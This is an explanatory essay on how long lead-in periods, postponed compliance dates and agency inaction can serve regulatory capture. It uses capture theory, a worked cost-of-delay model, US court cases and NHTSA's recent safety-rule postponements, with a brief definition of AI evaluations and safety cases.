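# Long compliance periods and postponed safety standards as a tool of regulatory capture

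## How a safety rule comes into force and what regulatory capture means

A safety law starts protecting people when firms have to obey it, which is often years after the legislature passes it. In the meantime, an agency has to turn the law's general aim into a technical requirement, and manufacturers have to redesign their products. Both jobs legitimately take time, but they also give an industry that would rather not comply a chance to prolong the delay. An industry that keeps winning extra time can avoid much of a rule's cost without having to argue that the rule is wrong. Economists and political scientists study this possibility under the heading of regulatory capture. It arises with cars, medical devices and tobacco products, and now with the most capable AI models.

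Even a modest safety measure can take years to adopt. Lewis (2026), in *Pedestrian Safety and Vehicle Regulatory Capture*, describes an American example. In 2015 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US agency for vehicle safety, proposed to add pedestrian protection to its ratings for new cars, which no car has to pass before it goes on sale. Under the new Trump administration, the agency suspended the plan in order to "reduce regulatory burden". Congress ordered the agency in 2021 to take the matter up again, and it published proposals in 2022 and 2023 and the revised programme in November 2024. During those nine years a large pickup truck could earn five stars however dangerous it was to people on foot.

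### From the statute to the first fine

A binding rule passes through several stages. A hypothetical example is a rule requiring a portable electric heater to switch itself off when it tips over.

The first stage is the statute. In March 2030 the legislature passes a law that orders a product-safety agency to write a tip-over requirement by March 2032. Newspapers can now report that the government has acted on heater fires, although no heater has changed yet. Legislators control how long this stage lasts and much of what follows. They can give the agency a deadline or leave it without one, and they can guarantee manufacturers a minimum period to prepare. Heater makers who lobby at this point have reason to ask for a loose deadline and a long preparation period.

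The technical standard comes next. It specifies the angle at which the switch must trip, how quickly it must trip, and how a laboratory should test it. The agency may write the standard itself or rely on a standards body, whose committees often include engineers from the firms that make the product. Manufacturers can slow the work by disputing the test data or disagreeing in committee. Other government offices can delay a draft, and a court can send a finished text back. An agency can also be slow without any opposition. Shapiro's *Old and New Capture* describes regulators who try to serve the public while procedural requirements and deep budget cuts hold them back. In the example, the agency publishes its final rule in June 2033, fifteen months late.

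The effective date follows in August 2033 and gives the rule legal force, but protection starts later. In European Union law, a regulation likewise "enters into force" on one date and "applies" from another. A new government can postpone the effective date of a rule that its predecessor published in its last weeks in office, and a court can suspend a rule while it hears a challenge.

The *compliance date* is the day from which firms are legally required to meet the rule. For the heaters, it is June 2036. The agency chooses the date, usually after asking manufacturers how long they need, which they know far better than the agency does. The agency can later change the date by issuing another rule, and the legislature can change it by statute.

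Enforcement is the last stage. A manufacturer that ignores the rule faces no consequences until an inspector buys a heater, tips it over and opens a case. In the example, this happens in the spring of 2037, seven years after the vote, and manufacturers' official preparation time accounts for three of those years. The agency can prolong this stage by announcing that it will not pursue violations for a season, and the legislature can do so by not paying for inspectors.

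### The vocabulary of delay

The three years from the rule's adoption in June 2033 to its compliance date in June 2036 are the *lead-in period*. The rule sets this length from the start, so a long lead-in period needs no later decision and attracts little notice.

A *phase-in* is a lead-in period in which duties take effect in stages, by date, firm size or share of products. The agency might require the switch in a third of each maker's heaters from June 2034, two thirds from June 2035 and all of them from June 2036. Or it might keep the June 2036 date for large makers and give small ones until 2038.

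*Postponement* means delaying a compliance date, or the deadline for writing a standard, after it has been set. For example, the agency might announce in early 2036 that manufacturers now have until June 2038 to comply. An amendment that gives the agency until 2034 to finish the standard it owed in 2032 is also a postponement, but it doesn't directly change manufacturers' duties and is easier to overlook.

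*Grandfathering* temporarily or permanently exempts products or plants that already existed when the rule began to apply. A short exemption would let shops sell the heaters already in their warehouses. If the exemption were permanent, a manufacturer could keep making any model it had registered before June 2036, possibly for decades after the deadline.

A *long-stop date* is the date on which a duty starts if the conditions for an earlier start have not been met. Suppose the switch becomes compulsory six months after a standards body publishes its test method. If the body never agrees on a method, the duty never starts. Adding a long-stop date of 1 January 2038 would make the switch compulsory by that day, even if the body still has not agreed on one.

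### What regulatory capture means

None of these devices is improper in itself, but an industry can use them to capture regulation. *Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry, through its own actions, steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. This definition is slightly shortened from the one that the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss give in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Their full definition also requires that the steering be consistent or repeated and that the industry intend it.

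Carpenter and Moss apply the term to legislatures as well as agencies. In *The Concept of Regulatory Capture*, the American judge Richard Posner (2014) limits it to firms subverting the agency that regulates them, and he distinguishes this from regulation that the legislature itself meant to serve private interests. If heater makers persuade legislators to write a ten-year lead-in period into the statute, the agency that honours it is following the legislature's instructions. This could be capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition but not under Posner's. Since so many compliance dates originate in statutes, Carpenter and Moss's definition is more useful here.

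The idea that agencies drift towards the firms they oversee is older than the term "regulatory capture". In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. Olney wrote that the older such a commission got, the more it would lean towards the railroads' view. Carpenter and Moss point out that scholars have quoted this letter ever since as evidence of capture, although it contains only a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter.

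The political scientist Marver Bernstein developed the prediction into a theory in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). He argued that regulatory commissions pass through four phases: gestation, youth, a maturity in which they lose their vitality, and an old age of "debility and decline". The economist John Kenneth Galbraith said, in a remark reprinted in TIME's *Consumerism*, that after ten or fifteen years regulators become, with some exceptions, either an arm of the industry or senile. If this is right, a long lead-in period not only delays a safety rule but may also mean that the agency has become weaker or closer to the industry by the time it has to enforce it.

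Posner objects that the metaphor of ageing suggests a process internal to the agency, whereas Bernstein was describing an agency that outsiders attack and take over. In Weingast's (1978) model, capture depends more on public attention than on an agency's age. Producers dominate the agency's policy once the wider public stops voting on the issue, and a captured agency can revive when the public takes the issue up again.

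### Stigler's theory and what came after it

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation, and that the regulation works primarily for the industry's benefit from the beginning rather than after a period of decline. The state has a power to coerce that private firms lack, and Stigler listed four uses of it that an industry may seek: direct subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (or in favour of complementary ones), and price-fixing.

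Stigler considered control of entry most important, and he used oil to explain why. Quotas on imported petroleum cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, while $2.5 billion in cash would have been just as attractive to the industry. But refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new firm that entered the business to collect it, whereas a restriction keeps the benefit with existing firms.

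Stigler also tested the idea on the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. He expected higher limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railway hauls were long (trucks competed poorly over long distances) and where roads were good. All three effects were in the direction he expected. Together they explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks, where the effect of road quality was statistically weak.

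According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler drew on the economist Mancur Olson to explain why a democracy grants such favours even though consumers outnumber producers. A compact group of producers can organise to lobby and finance campaigns because each member has much at stake. Consumers each lose only a little, and most never learn of the issue. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that this argument became so closely tied to the idea of capture that many readers assume the phrase is Stigler's, although he never used it in his article.

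Later economists softened the claim. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a restatement by Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague at Chicago, who accepts that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms. For example, proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and an established company can bear that expense more easily than a small innovator.

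Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviewed the field and shifted the focus from who gains to how influence works. The review centred on a three-tier model in which a political authority depends on a regulator for information about a firm, and the firm knows more about itself than either of them. The regulator can then favour the firm by keeping quiet about what it learns. Compliance dates fit this model closely, because only the heater makers know whether new tooling takes one year or three. Dal Bó also covered the revolving door (officials who come from the industry or hope to join it), lobbying by means of information, and outright pressure, and described findings on the causes and consequences of capture as scarce. Moss and Carpenter, in *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of their 2014 volume, thought this was still broadly true, though less so each year.

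### Capture that adds rules and capture that delays them

The industries Stigler described wanted regulation, and he counted procedural delay among the things that reduced their gains from it. He cited a finding that natural gas cost 5 to 6 percent more in interstate than in intrastate trade because of the expense of federal reviews, including delay. By contrast, an industry facing a safety rule gains from the delay itself.

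Carpenter and Moss separate two kinds of capture. In *entry-barrier capture*, firms obtain rules that keep rivals out. In *corrosive capture*, they make the text, application or enforcement of a rule weaker or less costly to themselves than the legislature intended or the public interest would recommend. A postponement that an industry wins against the public interest is corrosive capture. Carpenter and Moss judge that this kind is probably now the more common, since health, safety and environmental rules have multiplied and few firms ask for more of them. Livermore and Revesz (2013), in *Regulatory Review, Capture, and Agency Inaction*, argue that special interests may seek delay, along with deregulation and weak rules, as often as they seek overregulation.

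Critics of capture will recommend different remedies depending on which of the two kinds they fear. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) fears that large technology companies will shape the rules meant to constrain them, to the disadvantage of newcomers, and concludes that legislators should mostly leave AI to general law. That conclusion follows if the danger is a barrier to entry, but not if it is corrosion, where fewer rules are what the companies wanted.

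Capture can also be strong or weak. Moss and Carpenter write *B* for the benefits of a regulation, *K* for its costs, *C* for the loss through capture, and η for the smallest net benefit that makes the regulation worth having. Capture is strong if *B* − *K* − *C* < η, in which case the public would be better off scrapping or replacing the rule. Otherwise it is weak. Two extra winters of heater fires raise *C*, but a switch that then prevents fires for thirty years is still worth having, so most capture through delay should be weak. It can be strong where products change so fast that a late rule regulates models nobody sells any more.

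A long delay does not by itself prove either kind of capture. The tooling may really take three years, or the first test method may have been faulty. Carpenter and Moss insist that showing an industry benefited from a policy is not enough, because it could have benefited through mistake or coincidence. An analyst must also show that the industry acted to bring about the policy and that the public was harmed. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a critical review of their book, Wallach doubts that any case could meet this standard without controversy, because the public interest is so hard to define. He has a point, but the looser standard has led to mistaken conclusions. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, many observers said that the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, had been captured. Investigators had documented bribery and excessive gifts at the agency,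 but one of the book's contributors shows that its preference for energy production had broad public support.

The same doubt applies to the suspended pedestrian ratings. Lewis reads the suspension as a policy that kept large-vehicle sales profitable for manufacturers, and it may well have had that effect. But a president who had campaigned against regulation could have ordered it without being asked by car makers, and the dates alone are not enough to tell whether they influenced the decision.

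### Two terms from AI safety

In rules for advanced AI models, an *AI evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, which developers and regulators use to judge its risks. For example, testers might give a model access to a practice computer network and record whether it can break in without help. A *safety case* is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer might argue that its model is safe to release as a coding assistant because it failed every break-in test, and attach the results along with its reasons for thinking the tests were hard enough.

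## What a delay is worth to firms and what it costs the public

A later compliance date saves a firm money because the firm keeps the money for new equipment longer and never pays the running costs of complying for the years of the delay. The firm would sensibly spend no more than this saving to win more time.

### The firm's gain and the public's loss

Suppose a heater maker would have to spend $100 million once on new tooling and then $20 million a year on switches and testing. Call the one-time cost *K* and the yearly cost *c*. (In the test for strong capture, *K* stood for all of a rule's costs.) The firm's discount rate *r*, here 8%, is the yearly return it can earn on money it doesn't have to spend. A dollar due in *t* years costs the firm e^(−*rt*) dollars today, since that amount, invested now, will grow to a dollar by then.

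If the firm complies on the original date and carries on for good, its total cost, seen from that date, is *K* plus all the discounted yearly payments, which add up to *c*/*r*. Moving the date back by *T* years leaves the payments as they were but starts them *T* years later, so the whole cost shrinks by the factor e^(−*rT*). The firm gains the difference:

gain = (*K* + *c*/*r*)(1 − e^(−*rT*))

For the heater maker, *K* + *c*/*r* is $350 million and 1 − e^(−0.16) is about 0.148, so a two-year delay is worth about $52 million. About $37 million of that is running cost that the firm never pays, and the other $15 million is the value of keeping the $100 million for two more years.

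The public loses whatever the rule would have prevented in the meantime. If that harm is worth *h* a year, the loss is:

loss = (*h*/*r*)(1 − e^(−*rT*))

With *h* at $60 million, a two-year delay costs the public about $111 million. Society as a whole is $59 million worse off, because the firm's $52 million saving offsets part of the harm. If the firm would have passed some of its costs on to customers, part of that saving would go to them. The same formulas apply to a lead-in period that is two years longer than necessary.

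A second two-year postponement raises the firm's total gain to about $96 million and the public's loss to about $205 million. Valued as of the original date, the second delay adds only $44 million to the firm's gain because it comes later. But when the new date is close, another two years are again worth $52 million in that day's money, so the firm has as much reason to ask for a delay as it had the first time.

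These sums also limit what a firm would rationally spend on lobbying, though it would prefer to spend far less. If a campaign gives the heater maker a 25% chance of a two-year delay that it had no chance of getting otherwise, the campaign is worth up to a quarter of $52 million, or about $13 million. If there was already a 10% chance that the agency might grant the delay, lobbying adds only 15 percentage points and is worth less than $8 million.

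### Concentrated gains and diffuse losses

By the same reasoning, removing that 25% chance of delay would be worth up to $28 million to the public. The public should therefore be able to outspend the firm two to one, but it rarely does. Olson's argument, on which Stigler drew, accounts for this. Spread over 100 million people, a loss of $111 million is $1.11 each. For most people, the time needed to read the agency's notice is worth more than that, and anyone who did read it and object would do all the work for a tiny share of the benefit.

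The $1.11 is an average, and the harm falls on the few families who have a fire. Nobody knows in advance which families those will be, so the people with the most at stake have no reason yet to organise. But the heater maker knows exactly what it stands to gain and already employs people to deal with the agency.

Firms face a milder version of the same problem. If five equal firms shared the $52 million, a 25% chance of getting it would be worth about $2.6 million to each, and each would prefer that the other four pay for the campaign. Five firms can solve this through a trade association, but 100 million people are much harder to organize.

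In 1976 Peltzman extended Stigler's theory to show why an industry's political gains are limited. In his model an official seeks support from both producers and consumers, and favours producers until going further would lose as much support from consumers as it gained from the industry. Applied to compliance dates, the model implies that officials will often grant some delay, but less than the industry wants. As in Weingast's model, the industry will do better when few people are paying attention, even if the public loses more than the firms gain.

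### When the balance changes

The example assumes that the harm and the costs stay the same over time. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| A two-year delay when ... | Firm gains | Public loses |
|---|---|---|
| nothing else changes | $52m | $111m |
| the harm doubles every year | $52m | $236m |
| tooling costs half as much after two years | $94m | $111m |
| tooling and yearly costs both halve for firms that waited | $201m | $111m |
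| the rule prevents only $20m of harm a year | $52m | $37m |

If the harm grows at a rate *g*, the public's loss becomes *h*(1 − e^(−(*r*−*g*)*T*))/(*r* − *g*). If harm doubles every year because sales of a dangerous product are doubling, a second two-year postponement would cost the public about $803 million, compared with $236 million for the first. The firm's gain stays the same unless its own costs grow too, so its lobbying can't be used to judge how much more the delay now costs the public.

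Harm can also outlast the delay. A heater sold without a switch in the last month before the compliance date may be used for ten years. For durable products, *h* should count all the future harm from one year's sales. Andrew deLaski of the Appliance Standards Awareness Project, which campaigns for efficiency standards, used this method for three kinds of equipment, including home furnaces. In remarks that the Institute for Local Self-Reliance reproduced, he said that each year of delay cost more than $7 billion in energy over the lifetimes of the inefficient equipment sold.

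Falling costs strengthen the case for waiting. If the tooling will be half the price in two years, society saves as well as the firm, and the net cost of the delay drops from $59 million to about $17 million. If running costs would also halve, but only for firms that had waited, society as a whole would be better off waiting. But this argument relies on prices falling even if firms wait. Equipment often gets cheaper because firms buy it and suppliers learn to make it, and a delay puts off that learning.

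In the last row of the table, the delay leaves society about $15 million better off. A delay benefits society whenever *h* is less than *c* + *rK*, which is $28 million a year for the heater maker. A rule that meets this condition costs more than it saves, and dropping it would be even better than delaying it.

Official forecasts suggest that few rules in force are like this. *Written Testimony of Robert Weissman* (Weissman, 2016) cites White House budget office totals for major US rules that the office reviewed in the decade to September 2014, with benefits of $216 billion to $812 billion a year and costs of $57 billion to $85 billion. Weissman, president of the consumer group Public Citizen, adds that agencies adopt very few major rules whose projected costs exceed their benefits, such as the rule on automatic train braking, and usually do so on direct orders from Congress. However, the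 totals rest on the agencies' own estimates and cover only rules for which an agency put a dollar value on both benefits and costs. They also don't show whether any single rule's benefits exceed its costs. For the six major rules of 2003, the benefits ranged from $1.6 billion to $4.5 billion, against costs of about $2 billion.

### Published estimates

Agencies seldom put a dollar value on their own postponements, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did so for a rule on the water that farms use on fruit and vegetables. FDA's *Standards for the Growing, Harvesting, Packing, and Holding of Produce* (2019) postponed the compliance dates by two to four years for all covered produce except sprouts. To estimate the effect, the agency started the costs and benefits it had forecast for the original rule at a later date, much as the formulas above do. It estimated that over the ten years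 from 2016, at a discount rate of 3%, the postponement would save farms about $12 million a year and cost consumers about $104 million a year in extra illness. The agency conceded that, over a longer period, part of the farms' saving was only a deferred cost.

FDA also estimated that the postponement would leave about 31,300 illnesses unprevented. This is a yearly figure, because the agency divided the yearly loss by the average cost of an illness, though its wording suggests a total for the ten years. Opponents had warned of more than 730,000 extra cases, and the agency said it did not know how they had calculated that number.

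The agency said in its defence that farms found the sampling and testing requirements too complicated to follow. If so, the original rule would have prevented less illness than forecast, and the true *h* was lower. FDA later redesigned the requirements. Its central estimate for the new version was a benefit of $10.1 million a year, apparently measured against the original, with a range from a loss of $29.4 million to a gain of $51.0 million. According to FDA's *Regulatory Impacts*, the redesign added about $17.7 million a year in costs. On these figures, consumers gained little from the delay.

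Cement plants offer another, rougher comparison. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had estimated that its 2010 limits on their emissions would prevent 960 to 2,500 premature deaths a year. When the agency proposed moving the compliance date from 2013 to 2015, *EPA Dirties Clean Air Legacy*, by the environmental law group Earthjustice, doubled those figures to put the toll of the delay at 1,920 to 5,000 deaths. This assumes that no plant would cut its emissions before it had to. The trade magazine Concrete Products (2013) reported that the revised rule would cut compliance costs by $52 million (the same figure as in the heater example, by coincidence), but that saving comes from the whole revision, not just the later date.

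The best-known kind of estimate adds up yearly tolls across several rules. One example is *The Cost of Regulatory Delay* (2011), a brief that the think tank Demos compiled with trade unions and consumer groups to oppose new procedural requirements for agencies. Its largest figure is 26,000 preventable deaths for each year without limits on toxic air pollution from power plants, industrial boilers and cement plants. Demos credits EPA's analysis for this figure but does not show the calculation.

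The figure of 26,000 matches the sum of the upper ends of EPA's ranges for power plants, boilers and cement plants. EPA's *Proposed Mercury and Air Toxics Standards* (2011) gave 6,800 to 17,000 deaths a year for power plants, and the Congressional Research Service (2011) reports EPA's range for boilers as 2,500 to 6,500. EPA then lowered its estimate for the final power-plant rule to at most 11,000 deaths, according to the environmental group EDF, which would reduce the combined upper end to 20,000. The lower ends of the original ranges still add up to about 10,300 deaths for each year of delay. EPA counted deaths from fine particles and did not estimate the benefits of reducing exposure to mercury and the other toxic pollutants.

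Demos's figures for silica and eggs are, if anything, too low. Silica is a dust that scars the lungs of construction and foundry workers. Demos put its toll at 60 deaths a year, a figure from a 2003 report on an early draft of the rule written by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency for workplace safety. The Regulatory Review's *Dangerous Dust and Deadly Delay* (2013) reports that the rule OSHA proposed ten years later could save nearly 700 lives a year. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* gives OSHA's estimate for the final rule as more than 500. For eggs, Demos listed 2,000 people sickened as a yearly cost, but that was the toll of one salmonella outbreak in 2010. FDA forecast that the egg rule would prevent 79,000 illnesses and 30 deaths a year, which Demos also cites.

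Other entries contain errors. Demos assumed that a rule on fresh produce would prevent half of the illnesses caused by produce, which would mean 3,562 fewer hospital admissions a year. It then wrote that each week of delay would put 700 people in hospital, but its yearly figure works out at fewer than 70 a week.

Demos's figure of 132 deaths from the delay of OSHA's construction crane rule has a clearer origin. GAO's *Department of Labor, Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (2010), a report by Congress's audit office, gives OSHA's forecast that the rule would prevent 22 deaths and 175 injuries a year. OSHA valued the benefits at $209.3 million and the costs at $154.1 million. Demos multiplied the 22 deaths by the six years between a consensus draft in 2004 and the final rule in 2010. OSHA had earlier expected the rule to prevent 53 deaths a year, at a cost of only $83 million,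 but it changed its source of accident data before the final analysis, as the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2010) explains. The estimate of deaths from the delay therefore depends on which forecast is used.

Those six years are poor evidence of capture, because the industry had asked for the crane rule and its representatives had helped write the 2004 draft. An OSHA official cited by Demos blamed procedural requirements, which took up about half the time the agency spent developing new rules.

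Public Citizen blames industry influence for other delays. One example in its *Public Pays Price as Eight Key Food Safety, Financial, Worker Safety* (2013) is a rule, ordered by Congress in 2008, to let drivers see what is behind their cars. The vehicle-safety agency estimated that the rule would prevent 95 to 112 deaths a year, yet the draft had been at the White House since November 2011 without public explanation. The lack of explanation is hard to defend, but it doesn't show who wanted the delay.

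GAO's *Energy Efficiency* (2007) found that the US Department of Energy had missed all 34 deadlines that had come due for appliance and equipment standards, some by as much as 15 years. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which does technical analysis for the department, estimated that the delays for four types of household appliance would cost at least $28 billion in forgone energy savings by 2030. Experts GAO consulted attributed the delays to slow legal review and a shortage of resources, but GAO could not establish the cause because the department did not keep the data needed to show where its rules were being delayed.

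## Why a delay is easier to win than a repeal

For the heater maker, a two-year delay is worth about $52 million and repeal $350 million, so a delay is the better thing to lobby for only if it is about seven times as likely to succeed for the same money. That is plausible under American law, because a repeal has to survive close scrutiny and many kinds of delay don't. Firms can also ask for a delay more than once. Five two-year delays in a row would be worth about $193 million, more than half as much as repeal.

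Repeal also becomes less attractive to firms over time. Shapiro (2019) observes in *Rulemaking Inaction and the Failure of Administrative Law* that firms may care little about repeal once they comply, since they can't recover much of what they have spent. After the heater maker has bought its tooling, repeal would save it only the $250 million in running costs.

### How courts treat repeal and inaction

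Congress can repeal a rule by passing a law, which needs a majority in both chambers and normally the president's signature. A 1996 statute bars senators from filibustering the repeal of a recently finished rule. An agency can also revoke its own rule, but it has to publish a proposal, take comments and defend its reasons if someone sues.

The leading case is *State Farm* (1983). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had revoked a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. The Supreme Court held unanimously that NHTSA had failed to explain why it dropped airbags, and a majority also found its reasons for dropping the belts inadequate. Shapiro describes judges as sceptical in such cases. An agency compiles evidence that some rule is necessary when it adopts one, and it has to overcome that evidence to revoke the rule.

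Changing a rule is easier than revoking it. In FCC v. Fox Television Stations (2009), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs good reasons for a new policy but doesn't have to prove that the policy is better than the old one. An agency can rely on this standard when it postpones a compliance date, and because it still agrees that the public needs the rule, it has to justify only the new date.

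Courts are most lenient with an agency that has not acted at all. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmentalists wanted the Interior Department to ban off-road vehicles from land that Congress had told it to protect. The Supreme Court refused to order a ban because Congress had let the department decide how to protect the land. People therefore cannot sue to enforce an agency's general duty to protect the public. Unless a statute requires a specific rule, they have to petition the agency for one and wait for an answer.

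If the agency denies a petition, Shapiro finds, courts will usually accept any plausible explanation, such as a shortage of money or science, or more urgent work. They have little to check it against, because the file may contain only the petition and the agency's reply. If the agency doesn't answer, the petitioner can sue over the delay. The court will consider six factors from a 1984 case, including whether Congress set a timetable and whether people's health is at stake. Courts have never settled how much each factor counts, and judges tend to accept that an agency is busy until so many years have passed that they no longer believe it.

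Courts sometimes overturn an agency's refusal to regulate because the agency wrongly claimed that it had no power to act. The Supreme Court did this in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), which concerned greenhouse gases from cars. Courts also review a refusal more closely if the agency has compiled a full record and then declines to issue the rule. An agency that wants to avoid regulating therefore does best to stop before it has gathered evidence that a court could use against it.

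Shapiro estimates that a significant rule takes at least 47 to 95 months to write, so a president who takes office after four years of inaction may leave before the missing rules are finished. Other scholars who studied rulemaking between 1950 and 1990 dispute that it takes this long. Shapiro answers that they counted many minor rules, which are quick to write, along with the controversial ones.

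### Whether agencies should be free to wait

In *The Law of "Not Now"* (2014), the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule make a serious case for letting agencies wait. Congress gives agencies more work than they have staff to do, and a judge who sees only the neglected rule can't easily tell what the agency would have to drop to write it. Waiting can also bring better information. Sunstein and Vermeule would still forbid an agency to defer a decision if Congress has set a deadline, if the deferral evades the statute in some other way, or if it amounts to abandoning the job.

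Shapiro accepts that courts are badly placed to rank an agency's priorities. But he objects that they treat a statute creating a safety agency as neutral between regulating and doing nothing, when it isn't. He wants judges to demand a detailed explanation when an agency gives a protective rule low priority. This would help when the explanation is thin, but a well-advised agency can write a long explanation.

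An agency that is giving in to an industry will say it is busy, but so will an agency that is short of staff, and in the second case it may well be true. NHTSA had 790 employees at its peak in 2024 and 554 in January 2026, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). Congress had ordered it to write 22 rules between 2012 and 2015. By 2022 it had finished six, all late. A court order to finish one of the remaining rules might have delayed another. An industry that can't persuade the agency to drop a rule may still benefit if Congress cuts the agency's budget, and no court will review the cut.

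### The tools of delay before a rule is finished

The simplest way to slow a rule is to ask for more study. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner argues that American procedure rewards firms for submitting too much information. An agency has to consider the comments it receives and answer the important ones, or a court may send the rule back. Nothing limits how long or technical the comments can be, and a firm that leaves out an argument may lose the right to raise it in court later. The agency's staff spend months working through the material, while public-interest groups with only a few employees drop out. Wagner calls the result *information capture*, and it can happen without bribes or promises of jobs. It is hard to diagnose because a thousand pages from the heater makers may include data on tooling that the agency needed.

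*Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, examined 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. The standards took more than seven years on average to complete, with individual times ranging from 15 months to 19 years. GAO attributed the long timelines to the growing number of procedural steps, changes in priorities, and the heavy burden of proof that OSHA faces in court. The average excludes rules that OSHA abandoned and those it was still writing in 2010.

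One of the slow rules covered lift-slab construction, in which builders cast concrete floors on the ground and then raise them into place. Safety+Health's *‘Needlessly delayed’* (2013) reports on a Senate hearing where the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, recounted the rule's history. OSHA announced that it might ban workers from the site during lifting. Five years later, in 1987, a building in Connecticut collapsed during construction and killed 28 workers. OSHA issued the rule three years after the collapse. At the same hearing, Patrick McLaughlin of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, said that deadlines and shorter reviews had made agencies' analyses worse, and that a better rule can be worth waiting for. Peg Seminario of the trade union federation AFL-CIO replied that some of OSHA's earliest rules had taken only a couple of years, with decent analysis that held up in court.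 She said opponents of regulation ask for more analysis to slow it down.

A draft then goes to the White House. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) is supposed to finish its review within 90 days, but by the time of the hearing it had held OSHA's silica rule for more than two years. In The Regulatory Review's *The Anti-Capture Justification for Regulatory Review*, Livermore and Revesz nevertheless see OIRA as a possible defence against capture. They reason that it is harder to capture than a specialised agency because it deals with every industry, so any one industry gains less from cultivating it. It also consults other agencies, and its cost–benefit analysis counts the interests of people who don't lobby.

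Livermore and Revesz criticize OIRA for reviewing almost nothing except rules that agencies want to issue. An agency that is protecting an industry can avoid review by not sending OIRA a rule. They therefore propose that OIRA examine petitions that agencies have denied or left unanswered. Petitions would give OIRA a manageable list of cases drawn up by people outside government, and agencies would still set most of their own priorities.

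Their proposal depends on OIRA being as hard to capture as they think. Seminario said at the hearing that Sunstein, when he ran OIRA, had told her the budget office routinely met industry representatives but not advocates for workers. This is one side's account of the conversation, but if it is right, an industry may gain more from cultivating OIRA than the theory implies.

Some draft rules disappear without any review. In its last days, the Biden administration announced proposals on carbon dioxide pipelines and methane leaks, but the Federal Register had not published them when President Trump took office in January 2025. According to ProPublica, the new administration could therefore drop them without formally withdrawing them. Former officials told ProPublica that administrations sometimes leave an inherited proposal unfinished because withdrawing it would attract criticism.

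Lawsuits can delay a rule even after the agency has finished it. NHTSA adopted a standard for automatic emergency braking in May 2024 and estimated that it would save at least 360 lives a year. The National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* describes what followed. The carmakers' trade association petitioned NHTSA to reconsider, won small changes, and sued on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of president. In February the new administration asked the court to pause the case while the government reviewed the rule. The court granted the request, which nobody opposed. The carmakers never had to show that the rule was unlawful, because the government had stopped defending it.

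### Postponing a finished rule

Once a rule is final, an agency has to make a visible decision to delay it, which makes the delay easier to challenge. Several agencies learned this after the change of president in January 2017.

EPA suspended its limits on methane leaks from oil and gas wells for 90 days while it reconsidered them. The federal appeals court in Washington struck down the suspension in *Clean Air Council v. Pruitt* (July 2017). The court held that delaying a rule's effective date amounts to amending or revoking the rule, so EPA needed legal authority for the delay and in this case had none.

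A federal court in California ruled in October 2017 that an agency's power under US law to postpone a rule's effective date while a lawsuit is pending does not extend to compliance dates. The Bureau of Land Management, which leases public land for drilling, had used this power to delay its rule on wasted gas. The rule's effective date had already passed by then, but companies did not yet have to meet its main requirements.

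NHTSA also lost in court after it indefinitely delayed higher fines for carmakers that miss fuel-economy standards. In *NRDC v. NHTSA* (2018), the appeals court in New York found that the agency had no authority to delay the fines and no good cause for doing so without first asking for public comment.

EPA asked for public comments before postponing a chemical plant accident rule by 20 months, but the court still struck down the delay in *Air Alliance Houston v. EPA* (August 2018). The Clean Air Act allowed a delay of only three months for reconsideration, and the agency had not properly explained why its earlier findings no longer justified the original date. By the time the court ruled, however, the rule had been on hold for more than a year. Plant owners kept the money they had saved in that time, so companies can benefit from a postponement even if a court later finds it unlawful.

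Under these rulings, an agency can still change a date if it has the authority, follows the procedure and gives adequate reasons. NHTSA moved or proposed to move at least four compliance dates in 2025 and 2026.

| Safety standard | Earlier compliance date | New date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-impact test for child seats | June 2025 | December 2026 | Proposal, with enforcement suspended in the meantime |
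| Seat-belt reminders | September 2026 (front), September 2027 (rear) | September 2028 | Interim rule, with comments afterwards |
| Seat-belt anchorage tests, vehicles over 10,000 pounds | September 2027 | September 2030 | Proposal |
| Automatic emergency braking, large carmakers | September 2029 | September 2031 | Proposal |

Industry had asked NHTSA to reconsider each of these rules. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that companies asked for a later date for the seat-belt reminder rule. NHTSA (2026) granted one in April, effective immediately, and invited comments until late May. FreightWaves' *OEMs win one in DC* reports that the agency acted on a petition about the anchorage rule from the Engine Manufacturers Association, which argued that NHTSA had tested the new procedure only on light passenger vehicles. This objection was specific and technical, and the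 agency left the 2027 date in place for most lighter vehicles.

The proposal on emergency braking is harder to assess. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a press release of November 2026, quotes the agency's head as saying both that the technology is standard on almost all new cars and that it has progressed less than expected. The two statements are compatible, because the 2024 rule requires much better performance than today's systems deliver, especially at high speed and in the dark. NHTSA's evidence is preliminary tests on model year 2025 cars. These show that carmakers were far from meeting the rule's requirements four years before the deadline, but not that they couldn't have met them in time.

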